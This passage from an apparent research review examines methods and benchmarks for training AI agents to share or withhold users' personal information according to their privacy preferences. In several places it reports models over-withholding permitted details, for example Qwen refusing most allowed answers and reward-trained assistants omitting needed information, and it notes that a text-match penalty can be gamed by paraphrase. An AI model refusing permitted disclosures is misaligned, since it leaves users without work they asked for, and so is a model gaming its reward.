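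This works fairly well on some models. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports results on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents leak private details when they act for a user. CI-RL reduced the leak rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 50.3% to 33.7% without making it less helpful. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked much less to begin with, did not improve.

A text search is easy to get around. If the restricted list contains "£42,000", a letter to the landlord could give the salary as £3,500 a month without penalty. Tamber and colleagues also found that 28 of the 729 examples in the CI-RL dataset put the same value on both lists. In one, a hotel booking, the assistant earns both a reward and a penalty for writing "250 attendees". *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis that includes the CI-RL work, accepts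 that privacy norms are subjective and change over time, but argues that even partial adherence can make agents more trustworthy. That defence is reasonable for clear cases, but a single list from a single model can't record that people disagree.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, replaced the text search with a language model that judges whether a response reveals each item on a list, so paraphrases count as leaks. They took the lists from PrivacyLens. If L is the share of listed items that a response reveals and H is its helpfulness from 0 to 1, the reward in one of their settings is:

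R = −min(√L + H², 1) if L > 0

R = 0.3 + 0.7 × H² if L = 0

Suppose the list has four items, including the salary. A perfectly helpful letter that reveals only the salary scores −1, while a useless letter that reveals nothing scores 0.3. Every response that reveals a listed item scores below every response that doesn't, however much revealing it would help the user. If a tenant wants the landlord to see their salary, a letter that includes it can score well only if the salary isn't on the list.

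The lists are therefore the weak point. Cheng and colleagues cite a test in which their judge model and four people agreed well on whether a message revealed a listed item, with a kappa of 0.82. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Tamber and colleagues found that the PrivacyLens lists of sensitive items often include information the recipient asked for. In one task, the user emails a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the list includes her available dates.

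The choice of judge can also change the results. In the setting above, based on the original judge's scores, PrivAct reduced Mistral-7B's leak rate from 20.0% to 11.4% and slightly raised its helpfulness. Based on GPT-4o's scores for the same responses, PrivAct reduced the leak rate from 28.8% to 21.0% but also lowered helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.47.

### How PrivacyAlign collected its judgments

Tamber and colleagues used invented scenarios because collecting real ones would violate people's privacy. Three language models wrote the scenarios. Each scenario has a user, an instruction and records that mix relevant details with sensitive ones. In one, an aid worker asks the assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations. The records also contain the families' medical notes, which the officer doesn't need.

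The models then wrote possible final messages and judged one another's work. A pair of messages reached the annotators only if all three models considered both messages sensible, all three found a leak in at least one message, and most of the models preferred the same one. These filters select scenarios in which assistants make mistakes, but they probably also remove many of the cases that divide people. If the models all think that tenants should tell landlords their salary, two letters that differ only in whether they mention it would never reach an annotator who objects to sharing it.

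The annotators came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each person judged six pairs of messages. For every pair, they marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted relevant information, chose the better message and explained their choice in writing. They then saw an AI-generated list of the differences between the messages and could revise their answers.

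The interface also included an instruction to put privacy first. If annotators preferred the only message they had marked as leaking, it showed a warning they could dismiss. The warning helps catch mistakes, but it also discourages people from choosing a much more useful message with a small leak, even if that is their real preference. Some of the agreement between annotators may therefore come from the instructions.

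### Agreement on leaks and omissions

The table shows how often two annotators gave the same answer. The chance column is calculated from the other two.

| Judgment | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 44% | 0.606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | 51% | 0.558 |
| Whether a message omits something | 75.8% | 72% | 0.120 |

Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Annotators marked an omission in 16.5% of messages, so two people who marked omissions at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, mostly because neither marked anything. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 28 percentage points. If annotators had marked half of the messages and disagreed just as often, kappa would have been about 0.52.

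Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this base-rate effect, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The published rates imply that when one annotator marked a leak, a second marked the same message about 81% of the time. For omissions, the figure is only about 27%, not much above the 16.5% expected by chance, though annotators mostly agreed about which messages were complete.

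Omissions were hard to spot because annotators saw the two messages but not the records the assistant had searched. They could usually notice a missing detail only if the other message included it. If both letters to the landlord left out the user's moving date, an annotator might not know that the assistant had it.

The agreement on leaks doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement is about values. If everyone shared a view of each message but answered wrongly 12% of the time, two annotators would agree about 78% of the time. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes and 12% of people sincerely held the opposite view. A developer would want to average out the mistakes but not the sincere views.

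### Two ways to turn the judgments into a reward

Tamber and colleagues built two rewards from these annotations. One is a reward model that they trained to predict people's votes:

1. The model receives a task and the two annotated messages. It writes a short explanation, states whether each message leaks, and gives a whole-number score from −2 (the first message is clearly better) to +2 (the second is clearly better).
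2. The researchers put each annotator's preference on the same scale, with ±1 for a slight preference and 0 for a tie, and take the mean.
3. Training rewards the model for giving a score close to this mean and for matching the annotators' leak labels.
4. The finished reward model then helps train an assistant. The assistant writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model compares every pair in both orders. A response's reward is its average lead over the other three.
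5. Training makes the assistant more likely to write responses that score above the group's average.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one compares two responses directly instead of scoring each separately. It is still an aggregated privacy reward because it has no information about the user or who cast which vote.

The other reward needs no training. Its judge is an unchanged copy of the model that the researchers are training as an assistant. For each training prompt, the judge receives the two annotated messages and every annotator's labels, preference and written reasons. It then compares the assistant's new responses, using the annotations as guidance rather than as the correct answer. The last two steps are the same as before.

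With both rewards, the researchers subtract up to 4 points from a response shorter than half the average length of the annotated messages. Otherwise the assistant could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

The assistant doesn't see any annotations when it works for a real user. The individual annotators' notes given to the judge affect only the assistant's training, so this reward doesn't personalise the assistant either. A developer could try to tailor the reward to a user by showing the judge only annotations from people who resemble that user, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test this.

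### Votes that average to the same target

Suppose three annotators compare the two letters to the landlord, and positive votes favour withholding the salary. Two of them think that withholding is clearly better and the third thinks that it is clearly worse. Their votes are +2, +2 and −2:

(2 + 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ 0.67

For another pair of letters, two annotators slightly prefer to withhold the salary and the third has no preference:

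(1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Because the two cases have the same target, training doesn't teach the reward model to distinguish them. The model can give only whole numbers, and the closest to the target is +1, meaning that withholding is slightly better. That describes the second group's views fairly well, but nobody in the first group holds that view.

The dissenting vote lowers the target, which would have been 2 if all three votes were +2, but this only weakens the incentive to withhold. As in the 80/20 example, training on a weak incentive can still lead to withholding almost every time. The leak labels also lose information. If one annotator in three marks a leak, the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and "no" is closer to the annotators' labels.

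The judge that reads the annotations could distinguish these two cases. If the dissenter explained that landlords reject applicants who don't give a figure, the judge might even favour a compromise letter that gives an income range. But it also has to reduce each comparison to one score, and its instructions don't specify how much weight to give a firm minority.

The judge also can't take account of a view that none of the annotators expressed. At least half of the training prompts had only two annotators. If 20% of people want the salary stated, two randomly chosen annotators will both want it withheld 64% of the time. In those cases, the judge would receive a unanimous vote and no sign of the 20% who disagree.

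### Accuracy and results

The researchers trained reward models from three small open-weight models and tested them on 200 pairs kept out of training. The table shows how often each one correctly predicted the annotators' preference, including ties, and their judgment of whether a message was a leak.

| Model | Preference, before training | Preference, after training | Leak labels, after training |
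|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 77% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52% | 83% | 82% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so Nemotron's lead may be partly due to chance, but the improvement from training is far too large to be. The trained models predict the annotators' combined preference about as often as two annotators agree, although a group's preference should be easier to predict than one person's.

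These figures could still hide a group that the reward model serves badly, as overall accuracy did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment.

Tamber and colleagues then trained each small model as an assistant with both of their rewards and, for comparison, with CI-RL. Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the results using annotations on the test prompts. A clean response has neither a leak nor an omission.

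| Assistant | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| – CI-RL | 45.2% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| – trained reward model | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| – judge with annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| – CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| – trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| – judge with annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
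| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, original | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| – CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| – trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| – judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% | 17.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 36.8% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
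| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39.2% | 46.0% | 35.4% |

Training with any of the rewards made every small model leak less, and the judge with annotations always led to the largest share of clean responses. It brought Nemotron close to the two Gemini models, though Nemotron remained far behind GPT-5.5. The larger models also improved when given an extra instruction to consider who the sender and recipient are. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate to 14.5% and raised its share of clean responses to 70.7%.

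The trained reward model reduced leaks partly by teaching the assistants to withhold more. With Nemotron, it led to about as many leaks as the judge with annotations, but its omission rate was 11 percentage points higher. The most likely reason is that the researchers left the omission labels out of its training, because annotators had marked too few omissions for a reliable signal. The model was trained directly on leak labels, but it could learn about missing information only from the overall preferences of people who had been told to put privacy first.

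The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the difference, since both rewards came with the same instruction not to favour a response just because it is short and safe. The length penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a letter to a landlord can reach the required length with polite phrases while leaving out the moving date and the tenant's occupation along with the salary.

All of these rates depend on the annotators' norms. A tenant who disagrees with the people who judged a similar letter might see a leak in a response that counts as clean. Tamber and colleagues show that judge models agree more when given annotations, with their average kappa on leaks rising from 0.47 to 0.71. But judges given the same annotations will tend to agree even if the annotators are unrepresentative.

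Better evidence comes from comparing the judges' answers with the researchers' own careful labels for 30 pairs. When the judges saw annotations only for the other message in the pair, their average agreement with those labels on leaks rose from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.54. This suggests that annotations help the judges recognise leaks, at least as the researchers understand them.

The assistants trained with this judge also leaked less on PrivacyLens, which was not used in their training. Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the two Qwen models' rates fell by only about 2 percentage points. Given the problems with PrivacyLens's lists, these results are better evidence that the training carries over to new tasks than of the size of the benefit.

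### Disagreement the study did not measure

Tamber and colleagues warn that one reward can obscure legitimate disagreement, and they acknowledge that theirs can't exactly match any individual user's preferences. They add that an assistant trained on these annotations may give too little weight to the expectations of people from underrepresented backgrounds.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report results by annotator, group or country, so the study doesn't show whether its rewards harm minorities, or how much. The averaging example shows how such harm could occur. Any harm may be small for scenarios like the ration list, where few people would defend emailing a family's medical notes to a logistics officer.

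A breakdown of accuracy by country would be imprecise because the test prompts have only about 670 annotations. A country that supplied 5% of them would have about 33, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points for a reward model's accuracy there. The annotators' education and fluency in English would also make them a poor sample of many countries.

The data are even more limited for individuals. If an annotator chose the more private message in five of six pairs, their true rate of doing so could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. The six pairs might also involve anything from a grant application to an employee's absence, so they would reveal little about whether the person minds sharing a salary. Fitting a reward to each person requires many more judgments from each one, such as the roughly 88 annotations per person in the *CIDER* (2026) dataset.

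Six judgments per person, combined across 599 people, could still help separate mistakes from sincere disagreement. If some annotators are consistently stricter than others, those who mark more leaks than their fellow annotators on three of their pairs should tend to do the same on the other three. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, so a clear pattern would mean that the trained reward averages away some stable differences between people.

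## Phone permissions: describing one's preferences in a few sentences

An assistant that can't learn much about its user from six judgments could instead ask the user to describe, in a few sentences, what they are comfortable sharing and with whom. Smartphone permissions are a convenient way to test this. Apps request access to location, contacts, photos and other data, each request has a yes-or-no answer, and a typical user faces well over a hundred of them. The recipients are mostly companies, so the results may not apply to a letter about a salary, but researchers have many more decisions from each person here than PrivacyAlign collected.

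### Profiles from a few questions

Early permission assistants sorted users into groups. *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2014) asked 725 American smartphone users to rate from −2 to +2 how comfortable they would be with a particular app using a particular permission for a particular purpose. The purpose mattered a lot. On average, people were comfortable with an app using their approximate location for its own functions (1.16), but not with advertising software reading their contacts (−0.97).

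The researchers then grouped people with similar ratings. The group sizes in the table come from *Mobile App Privacy* (Sadeh, 2014), a talk by one of the researchers.

| Profile | Share of users | Typical ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fence-sitters | 48% | Comfortable with an app's own uses, close to neutral about advertising |
| Unconcerned | 22% | Comfortable with nearly everything |
| Advanced users | 18% | Dislike advertising and analytics, but accept sharing an approximate location |
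| Conservatives | 12% | Uncomfortable with outside companies, and with some of an app's own uses |

A single default based on everyone's average ratings correctly predicted 56% of the time whether to grant a permission, deny it or ask the user. Giving each person their group's default raised accuracy to 79%. Lin and colleagues compare the fence-sitters to Westin's pragmatists, but they based their own groups on people's judgments about particular disclosures.

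In 2016, Liu, Andersen and colleagues tried profiles on people's own phones in *Follow My Recommendations*. Their assistant asked a few questions about the apps a person had installed, matched the person to a profile and recommended settings. Participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. The assistant then prompted people to review their settings with daily messages about what the apps were doing, but they changed only 5.1% of the recommended settings they had adopted. The 49 people who used the assistant ended up more comfortable with their settings than the 23 who did not (Spice, 2016, *It's Automatic*).

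The 78.7% measures something different from the 79% in the earlier study. Participants saw each recommendation before deciding, so some may have accepted it just because it was offered, much as the shoppers in Pittsburgh tended to keep whichever gift card they held. The comparison group received no recommendations, so its settings don't show how often people would have made the same choices unaided. Participants changed few settings later, which is some evidence that the choices suited them, although people also leave settings alone out of inertia.

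### Matching the majority and matching a person

A language model can read a user's own words, so it doesn't need profiles. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 307 smartphone users, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote a privacy statement by answering four open questions about how comfortable they are sharing personal information, how they weigh privacy against convenience, which information they find sensitive and what makes them trust others. The median time spent was about eight minutes.

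Participants then decided whether to allow requests from 14 popular apps. The study covered 111 different requests, and the analysis uses 14,682 decisions, about 48 per person. For 84 of the requests, participants saw only the app and the permission. The other 27 included a situation, and the researchers classified these by how reasonable the request was:

- **Essential** requests are necessary for what the user is trying to do, such as camera access for a video call. Participants denied 8% of these.
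- **Sensitive** requests bring no clear benefit or have nothing to do with the app's purpose, as when Instagram wants the camera because the user liked a post. Participants denied 55%.
- **Discretionary** requests could reasonably go either way. Netflix, for example, offers to adjust the volume to background noise if it can use the microphone. Participants denied 54%.

The researchers gave the same requests to six language models without information about the user. The models matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of requests. The researchers then tested two models further, with and without each person's statement, and compared the answers with that person's own decisions.

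| | GPT-4o | Mistral Medium 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority, without statements | 80% | 84% |
| Matches individual decisions, without statements | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Matches individual decisions, with statements | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| Worst-matched person, without and with a statement | 38%, 22% | 27%, 17% |
| Best-matched person, without and with a statement | 90%, 100% | 91%, 100% |

A model can match the majority almost every time and still often disagree with individuals. If 65% of people deny each request, a model that always denies agrees with the majority on 100% of requests but with only 65% of individual decisions. The actual majorities were often not much larger. More than 75% of participants agreed on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests and 38 of the 84 requests without a situation. A developer who reported only agreement with the majority would make the assistant look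 considerably better than it seems to its users, and would hide the fact that it matches one person only 27% of the time.

Country would not have helped. Americans denied 55% of requests and Britons 56%.

### What the statements added

Personal statements raised agreement with individual decisions by an average of 3.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Mistral. These are small gains for eight minutes of writing, but the effect on individuals ranged from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 55.

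The statements helped most when people had strong views, stated them plainly and acted on them. One such person wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and then did so. Very privacy-conscious users also benefited more than most. The largest gains therefore went to people at either extreme, whom a pooled reward serves badly.

Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the ten people whose agreement fell the most. Some had written a strong statement and then decided the opposite way, for instance by describing themselves as relaxed but denying most requests. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, so their statements gave the model little useful information. Agreement was slightly higher for people who wrote longer statements, but length explained only about 3% of the variation between people. It made no clear difference whether participants filled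 in a form or talked to a chatbot, or whether the questions mentioned phones.

The improvement came entirely from the models denying access more often. With the statements, GPT-4o allowed access against the user's decision in 10.4% of cases instead of 16.4%, but denied access against the user's decision in 19.2% instead of 17.2%. Mistral changed in the same direction. In the example of the letter to the landlord, this would mean leaking less and omitting slightly more. That may be a good tradeoff, since leaks are harder to undo, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning individual preferences. If most people's statements mention some worry about privacy, they could make a model more cautious with everyone without giving it much information about how people differ. Researchers could test this by giving the model another participant's statement and measuring how much of the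 gain remains.

A comparison with majority opinion gives another reason to doubt that the statements captured individual differences very well. The published vote shares imply that an assistant that always gave the majority's answer would match about 70% of individual decisions on the discretionary requests, while both models matched about 66% with the statements. A developer with a poll on each of these requests could therefore have ignored what users wrote and done better on average. But such polls don't exist for most of the decisions an assistant will face, and following them would never serve the minority, so an assistant should probably use both polls and users' statements.

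### Changing one's mind

All of these percentages treat a participant's first decision as correct. The researchers also showed each participant up to eight decisions that GPT-4o had made using their statements, along with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. When GPT-4o's decision matched their own, participants agreed with it 99% of the time. The table covers the 611 cases in which one had allowed access and the other had denied it.

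| Participant's first decision | Cases | Agrees with the model | Disagrees | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 326 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Allow once | 65 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | 220 | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All | 611 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

When the model disagreed with their decision, participants accepted the model's choice about half the time, and much more readily when it was the more cautious one. They may have learned something, such as that an app works without the permission, and corrected a careless choice. Or they may have found a fluent explanation hard to argue with. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

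The difference between 60% and 27% suggests that people don't simply agree with whatever they read, since the direction wouldn't matter if they did. It doesn't rule out persuasion, though, because it is easy to write a convincing warning about almost any request, and few people want to seem careless about privacy. Those who denied access may also have thought harder about it, since people often allow access out of habit.

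The reasons participants selected suggest that those who had denied access and then accepted the model's decision to allow it were mostly responding to claims about the app. Of this group, 46% said that the model had taken the app's functions into account, 31% pointed to technical details, and only 22% said that it had considered their personal preferences. Among people who had denied access and rejected the model's decision, the most common reason, at 54%, was that the model had not properly considered their personal views.

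A stronger test would show half the participants the model's argument for allowing a request and the other half its argument for denying the same request. If both groups accepted the decision argued to them, their revised answers would reflect the explanations more than their own preferences.

### Which choice is the preference?

The same decisions by the assistant score very differently depending on the standard used to judge them. For the sensitive requests, GPT-4o with statements matched 55% of participants' first decisions. Its score rises to 79% if the disagreements that participants later resolved in the model's favour also count as successes. It is 87% if the standard is the researchers' own view that an assistant should deny all such requests.

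The 87% measures agreement with something closer to a privacy norm than a preference. Such a norm is useful for catching apps that ask for too much access, but 45% of participants' decisions allowed sensitive requests, and some of these participants may not mind. An assistant that overrules them should at least have a reason beyond the experts' classification.

Participants' first decisions may reflect their real preferences. A subset of participants reported which permissions they had actually granted on their phones, and they had also allowed 77% of these in the study. This check covers only granted permissions, because Android doesn't distinguish permissions that a user has denied from ones that never came up. Phone settings aren't a perfect standard either. *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), an early draft of the study of permission profiles, points out that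 what people report may not match what they do, while their settings may only reflect that they don't know what their apps do in the background.

Their way of dealing with this is worth copying. To build the profiles, they recruited 84 Android users and gave them a tool for changing permissions. In the second week, they sent each person a daily message about how often apps had used a permission and, when known, why, and they recorded the settings at the end. The participants therefore had relevant facts before they chose, but had not seen a recommended answer. (Nearly all were young men with modified phones, so the profiles themselves may not suit many other people.) An assistant helping with the landlord's letter could similarly tell the user that the landlord keeps applications on file for a year, ask whether to include the salary, and only then offer an opinion.

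When a user changes their mind because of a fact they had missed, the revised choice is usually the better guide. The case for preferring the revision is much weaker if the assistant's explanation only weighed privacy against convenience differently, because the assistant is supposed to learn that weighing from the user. A developer who trained a reward model on all the revised choices could end up modeling preferences that users had picked up from the assistant. Keeping the original choices and the explanations alongside the revised choices would at least let the developer check for this.

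### When a model ignores the stated policy

In the permissions study, GPT-4o still leaned toward its default answers after it was given people's statements of their preferences. For 31 of the requests that specified no situation, more than two-thirds of participants denied access. Without the statements, GPT-4o denied 28 of these requests and allowed three. With the statements, it denied the 28 about 91% of the time on average, but the other three only 35%.

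P3Bench, a benchmark released in August 2026 with *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, tests obedience more directly. It replaces the loose statement with an explicit list of which of 26 personal details an assistant may share. The strictest of its four policies allows only the user's name, and the others allow contact details, health information or lifestyle preferences. The model receives the policy, an invented user's details and a task such as booking an appointment, and must answer or refuse a question about one detail.

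The benchmark's main measure is how often a model does the same thing with the policy as without it when a detail suits the task but the user has forbidden it. The average was 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Gemma3-4B, both small open-weight models.

The 51% and 74% are not the rates at which the models leaked forbidden details, because a model that would have refused anyway is counted as ignoring the policy when it refuses, even though the user gets what they asked for. Qwen refused often, answering in only 2% to 7% of the cases that called for a refusal, and the published figures imply that leaks account for less than half of its 51%. Its main failure was omission, because it withheld 42% to 76% of the details that both the task and the policy allowed. Gemma's result is more worrying, because it answered 35% to 41% of the questions it should have refused.

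The remedy, REPAIR, changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. It works on attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. REPAIR handles three cases: the model should answer, refuse because of the user's policy, or refuse because the detail doesn't suit the task. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 100 examples of each case to find the heads whose activity best distinguishes the cases. For each new question, REPAIR uses a vote across the selected heads to decide which case applies. If the model should refuse, REPAIR overwrites those heads' activity with the average from correct refusals. If the model should answer, REPAIR only nudges their activity away from refusal, because overwriting it could erase the phone number or other detail the model needs to give.

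Under the policy that allows contact details, this cut Gemma's rate of wrongly answering from 41% to 4% and its rate of wrongly refusing from 38% to 7%. Results were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, which under the strictest policy still refused a third of the questions it should have answered, down from 74%. The benchmark also covers only details that fit into a fixed list. Larger models may follow such a list well enough not to need REPAIR, which requires access to the model's internals. A conditional preference, such as a tenant's wish to mention their salary only if the landlord insists, would be harder to put on any list.

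### Enforcing boundaries and asking when in doubt

Developers can withhold forbidden information from a model instead of relying on it to follow instructions. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people react to this. The 450 American participants provided real personal information and marked what they did not want others in the conversation to know. An AI agent then spoke for each of them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some agents had access to all of this information, some only to the unmarked information, and some to none of it.

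People whose boundaries the system enforced reported less concern about privacy (by 1.39 points on the survey's scale), more trust (0.88) and more willingness to use the agent (1.10) than people whose agent had access to everything. But people whose agent knew nothing about them gave similar ratings and were even less concerned. So users evidently appreciate an agent that can't leak their secrets, but these ratings don't show that the system balanced leaks and omissions well. The boundaries also applied to only a single conversation. Removing a salary from an agent's records would protect the user in a chat with colleagues but cause an omission in a letter to a landlord.

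The experiment also varied how much control participants had over sending messages. Some had to approve every message, some could only watch, and some had to approve only messages that a second model flagged as possibly sensitive. Among those whose agent had access to everything, people asked only about flagged messages were less worried and more trusting than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, even though they had less control. Constant requests for approval may tire people out or make the important ones harder to spot.

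Approval was weak evidence of consent. Only 62.7% of people whose agent had full access noticed that its messages contained information they had marked as sensitive. The share was 68% among those who got selective warnings and 62% among those who approved every message. A developer who treated each approved message as a preference for sharing would therefore misread many disclosures that users had explicitly ruled out but failed to notice.

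The permissions study's finding about confidence also fits with asking users selectively. Groschupp and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would handle 64% of requests if it allowed access only when completely certain, denied it whenever denial was more likely, and left the rest to the user. It would never allow access that the user had denied, but about 30% of its decisions would deny access that the user had allowed.

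Someone still has to decide what to ask users about. The model that flagged messages in the group chats had no information about the participants' own boundaries. It was accurate by general standards, with only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, though it missed 61 disclosures. But a detector like this relies on a shared idea of what is sensitive, so a user who, unlike most people, minds giving a restaurant their phone number might never get the chance to object.

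## ARIEL: inferring new decisions from a person's past ones

ARIEL, a system that Flemings and colleagues introduced in December 2025, relies on a user's past decisions to determine when to ask about a new one. When someone requests a piece of the user's data, ARIEL looks for earlier decisions that imply the answer, and passes the request to the user if it finds none. It doesn't need a written privacy statement, and it doesn't learn a reward.

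### From one approval to the next

Suppose a user once let their assistant give a bank their full Social Security number, which identifies people to the US government, to open an account. The same bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. The user has never decided on this exact request, but someone who agreed to share the whole number has little reason to withhold part of it. ARIEL reaches the same answer in four steps:

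1. It writes each request as the five parameters of contextual integrity. In this case, only the data type differs between the old request and the new one.
2. A language model ranks the possible values of each parameter for this user, except the subject, who is always the same. It ranks data types by sensitivity, recipients by trust, senders by their authority to share the data, and transmission principles by purpose and safeguards. If the user has approved a request involving their parents and refused the same request involving friends, parents rank as more trusted. General norms fill in whatever the user's decisions leave open.
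3. ARIEL finds the past requests that differ from the new one in at most one parameter and compares the ranks of the differing values. A past approval is a vote to allow the new request if the new value is no more sensitive, or the new recipient no less trusted. A past refusal is a vote to refuse if the new value is at least as sensitive, or the recipient no more trusted.
4. The majority of votes decides. If there are no votes, or a tie, ARIEL asks the user.

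These inferences work in only one direction. Approval to share part of the number doesn't imply approval to share all of it, and someone who refuses to share all of it may still agree to share part. Similarly, a tenant who gave a landlord an exact salary has in effect approved sharing an income range, but one who refused to give the exact figure might still accept a range.

ARIEL treats values on the same level as interchangeable, so its results depend on how finely the model divides them. One user's ranking of data types had six levels, with all highly sensitive health and medical data at the top. For that user, agreeing to share a blood test could lead ARIEL to approve the same recipient's request for a psychiatric diagnosis.

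Each ranking also has to fit every context. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that someone might consider their income more sensitive than their Social Security number with a parent, but less sensitive with a friend. Suppose a tenant tells a landlord their salary but not the details of an illness, so ARIEL ranks the illness as more sensitive. If the tenant has told a colleague about the illness, ARIEL could infer that the colleague may also know the salary, even though most employees at the Southeast Asian bank wanted to keep their salaries from colleagues.

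### What a personal history adds

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys. In one, people judged whether the provider of a smart speaker's voice assistant could share data such as their emails with recipients ranging from partners to advertisers. The researchers sampled 500 of these people and treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions and 10 as new requests. They did the same with 302 people from the other survey, who had judged the sharing of student data, such as a professor sending grades to parents.

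The situations were hypothetical, and neither survey was about AI agents. The researchers also dropped neutral answers from the smart-speaker data, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

Their main measure is the F1 score for appropriate sharing. It combines precision, the share of the system's approvals that the user agrees with, and recall, the share of the user's approvals that the system finds:

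F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is low if either precision or recall is low. It is more informative here than accuracy alone because people approved only 35% of the smart-speaker requests. A system that refused every request would be right 65% of the time but have an F1 of 0.

The table shows GPT-5's results on the 5,000 new smart-speaker requests. The last three columns are approximate and calculated from the published scores. Leaks and omissions are judged against each user's own answers.

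| Information given to GPT-5 | F1, appropriate sharing | Leaks | Omissions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 27.1 | 220 | 1,450 | 67% |
| The population's norms | 58.4 | 1,140 | 570 | 66% |
| The user's 60 past decisions | 79.0 | 110 | 540 | 87% |

Adding the population's norms more than doubled GPT-5's F1 but didn't make it more accurate. The norms only made it allow more sharing, so it wrongly withheld information less often but leaked it more often. This is odd, because all 13 norms described sharing that people consider inappropriate. GPT-5 may have treated anything missing from the list as acceptable. On the education data, where the list covered both appropriate and inappropriate sharing, its F1 fell from 62.9 to 51.2.

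Both errors were lower with the user's own history than with the list of norms. But a list of 13 norms is a weak substitute for an aggregated privacy reward, which could learn how most people judged each of the survey's 825 different requests. Such a reward might close part of the gap between 66% and 87%.

*CIDER* also found that history helps, in a study of disclosures between people who know each other. Giving GPT-5.4 a person's answers about six past scenarios raised its accuracy in predicting that person's decisions from 61.9% to 72.5%. For most of the 12 models, though, history reduced one type of error partly by increasing the other. The models also sometimes followed norms over the person's history. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted that a generally permissive person would reject a disclosure because the sender had a professional duty of confidentiality, but the person had accepted it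 in every form.

### Where ARIEL's gain comes from

ARIEL raised GPT-5's F1 on the smart-speaker data from 79.0 to 87.4, but it answered only 3,810 of the 5,000 requests and left the rest to the user. On those 3,810, GPT-5 scored 85.7 without ARIEL, with the user's history in its prompt. So 6.7 of the 8.4 points come from skipping harder requests, and only 1.7 from better answers. The published scores imply about 303 errors on these requests with ARIEL and about 322 without it.

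The next table makes the same comparison for the three large models in the study. All scores are F1 for appropriate sharing.

| Data and model | Share ARIEL answered | History prompt, all requests | History prompt, requests ARIEL answered | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speakers, GPT-5 | 76% | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart speakers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart speakers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
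| Education, GPT-5 | 53% | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

ARIEL's main reported result is a reduction of up to 40.6% in F1 error, meaning the shortfall from a perfect score. That figure compares ARIEL on the education data with a history prompt that allowed GPT-5 to answer "undetermined". GPT-5 decided 2,961 of the 3,020 requests with that prompt, while ARIEL decided 1,603. On those 1,603 requests, ARIEL's error is 15.2, compared with 18.0 for the plain history prompt, a reduction of about 16%.

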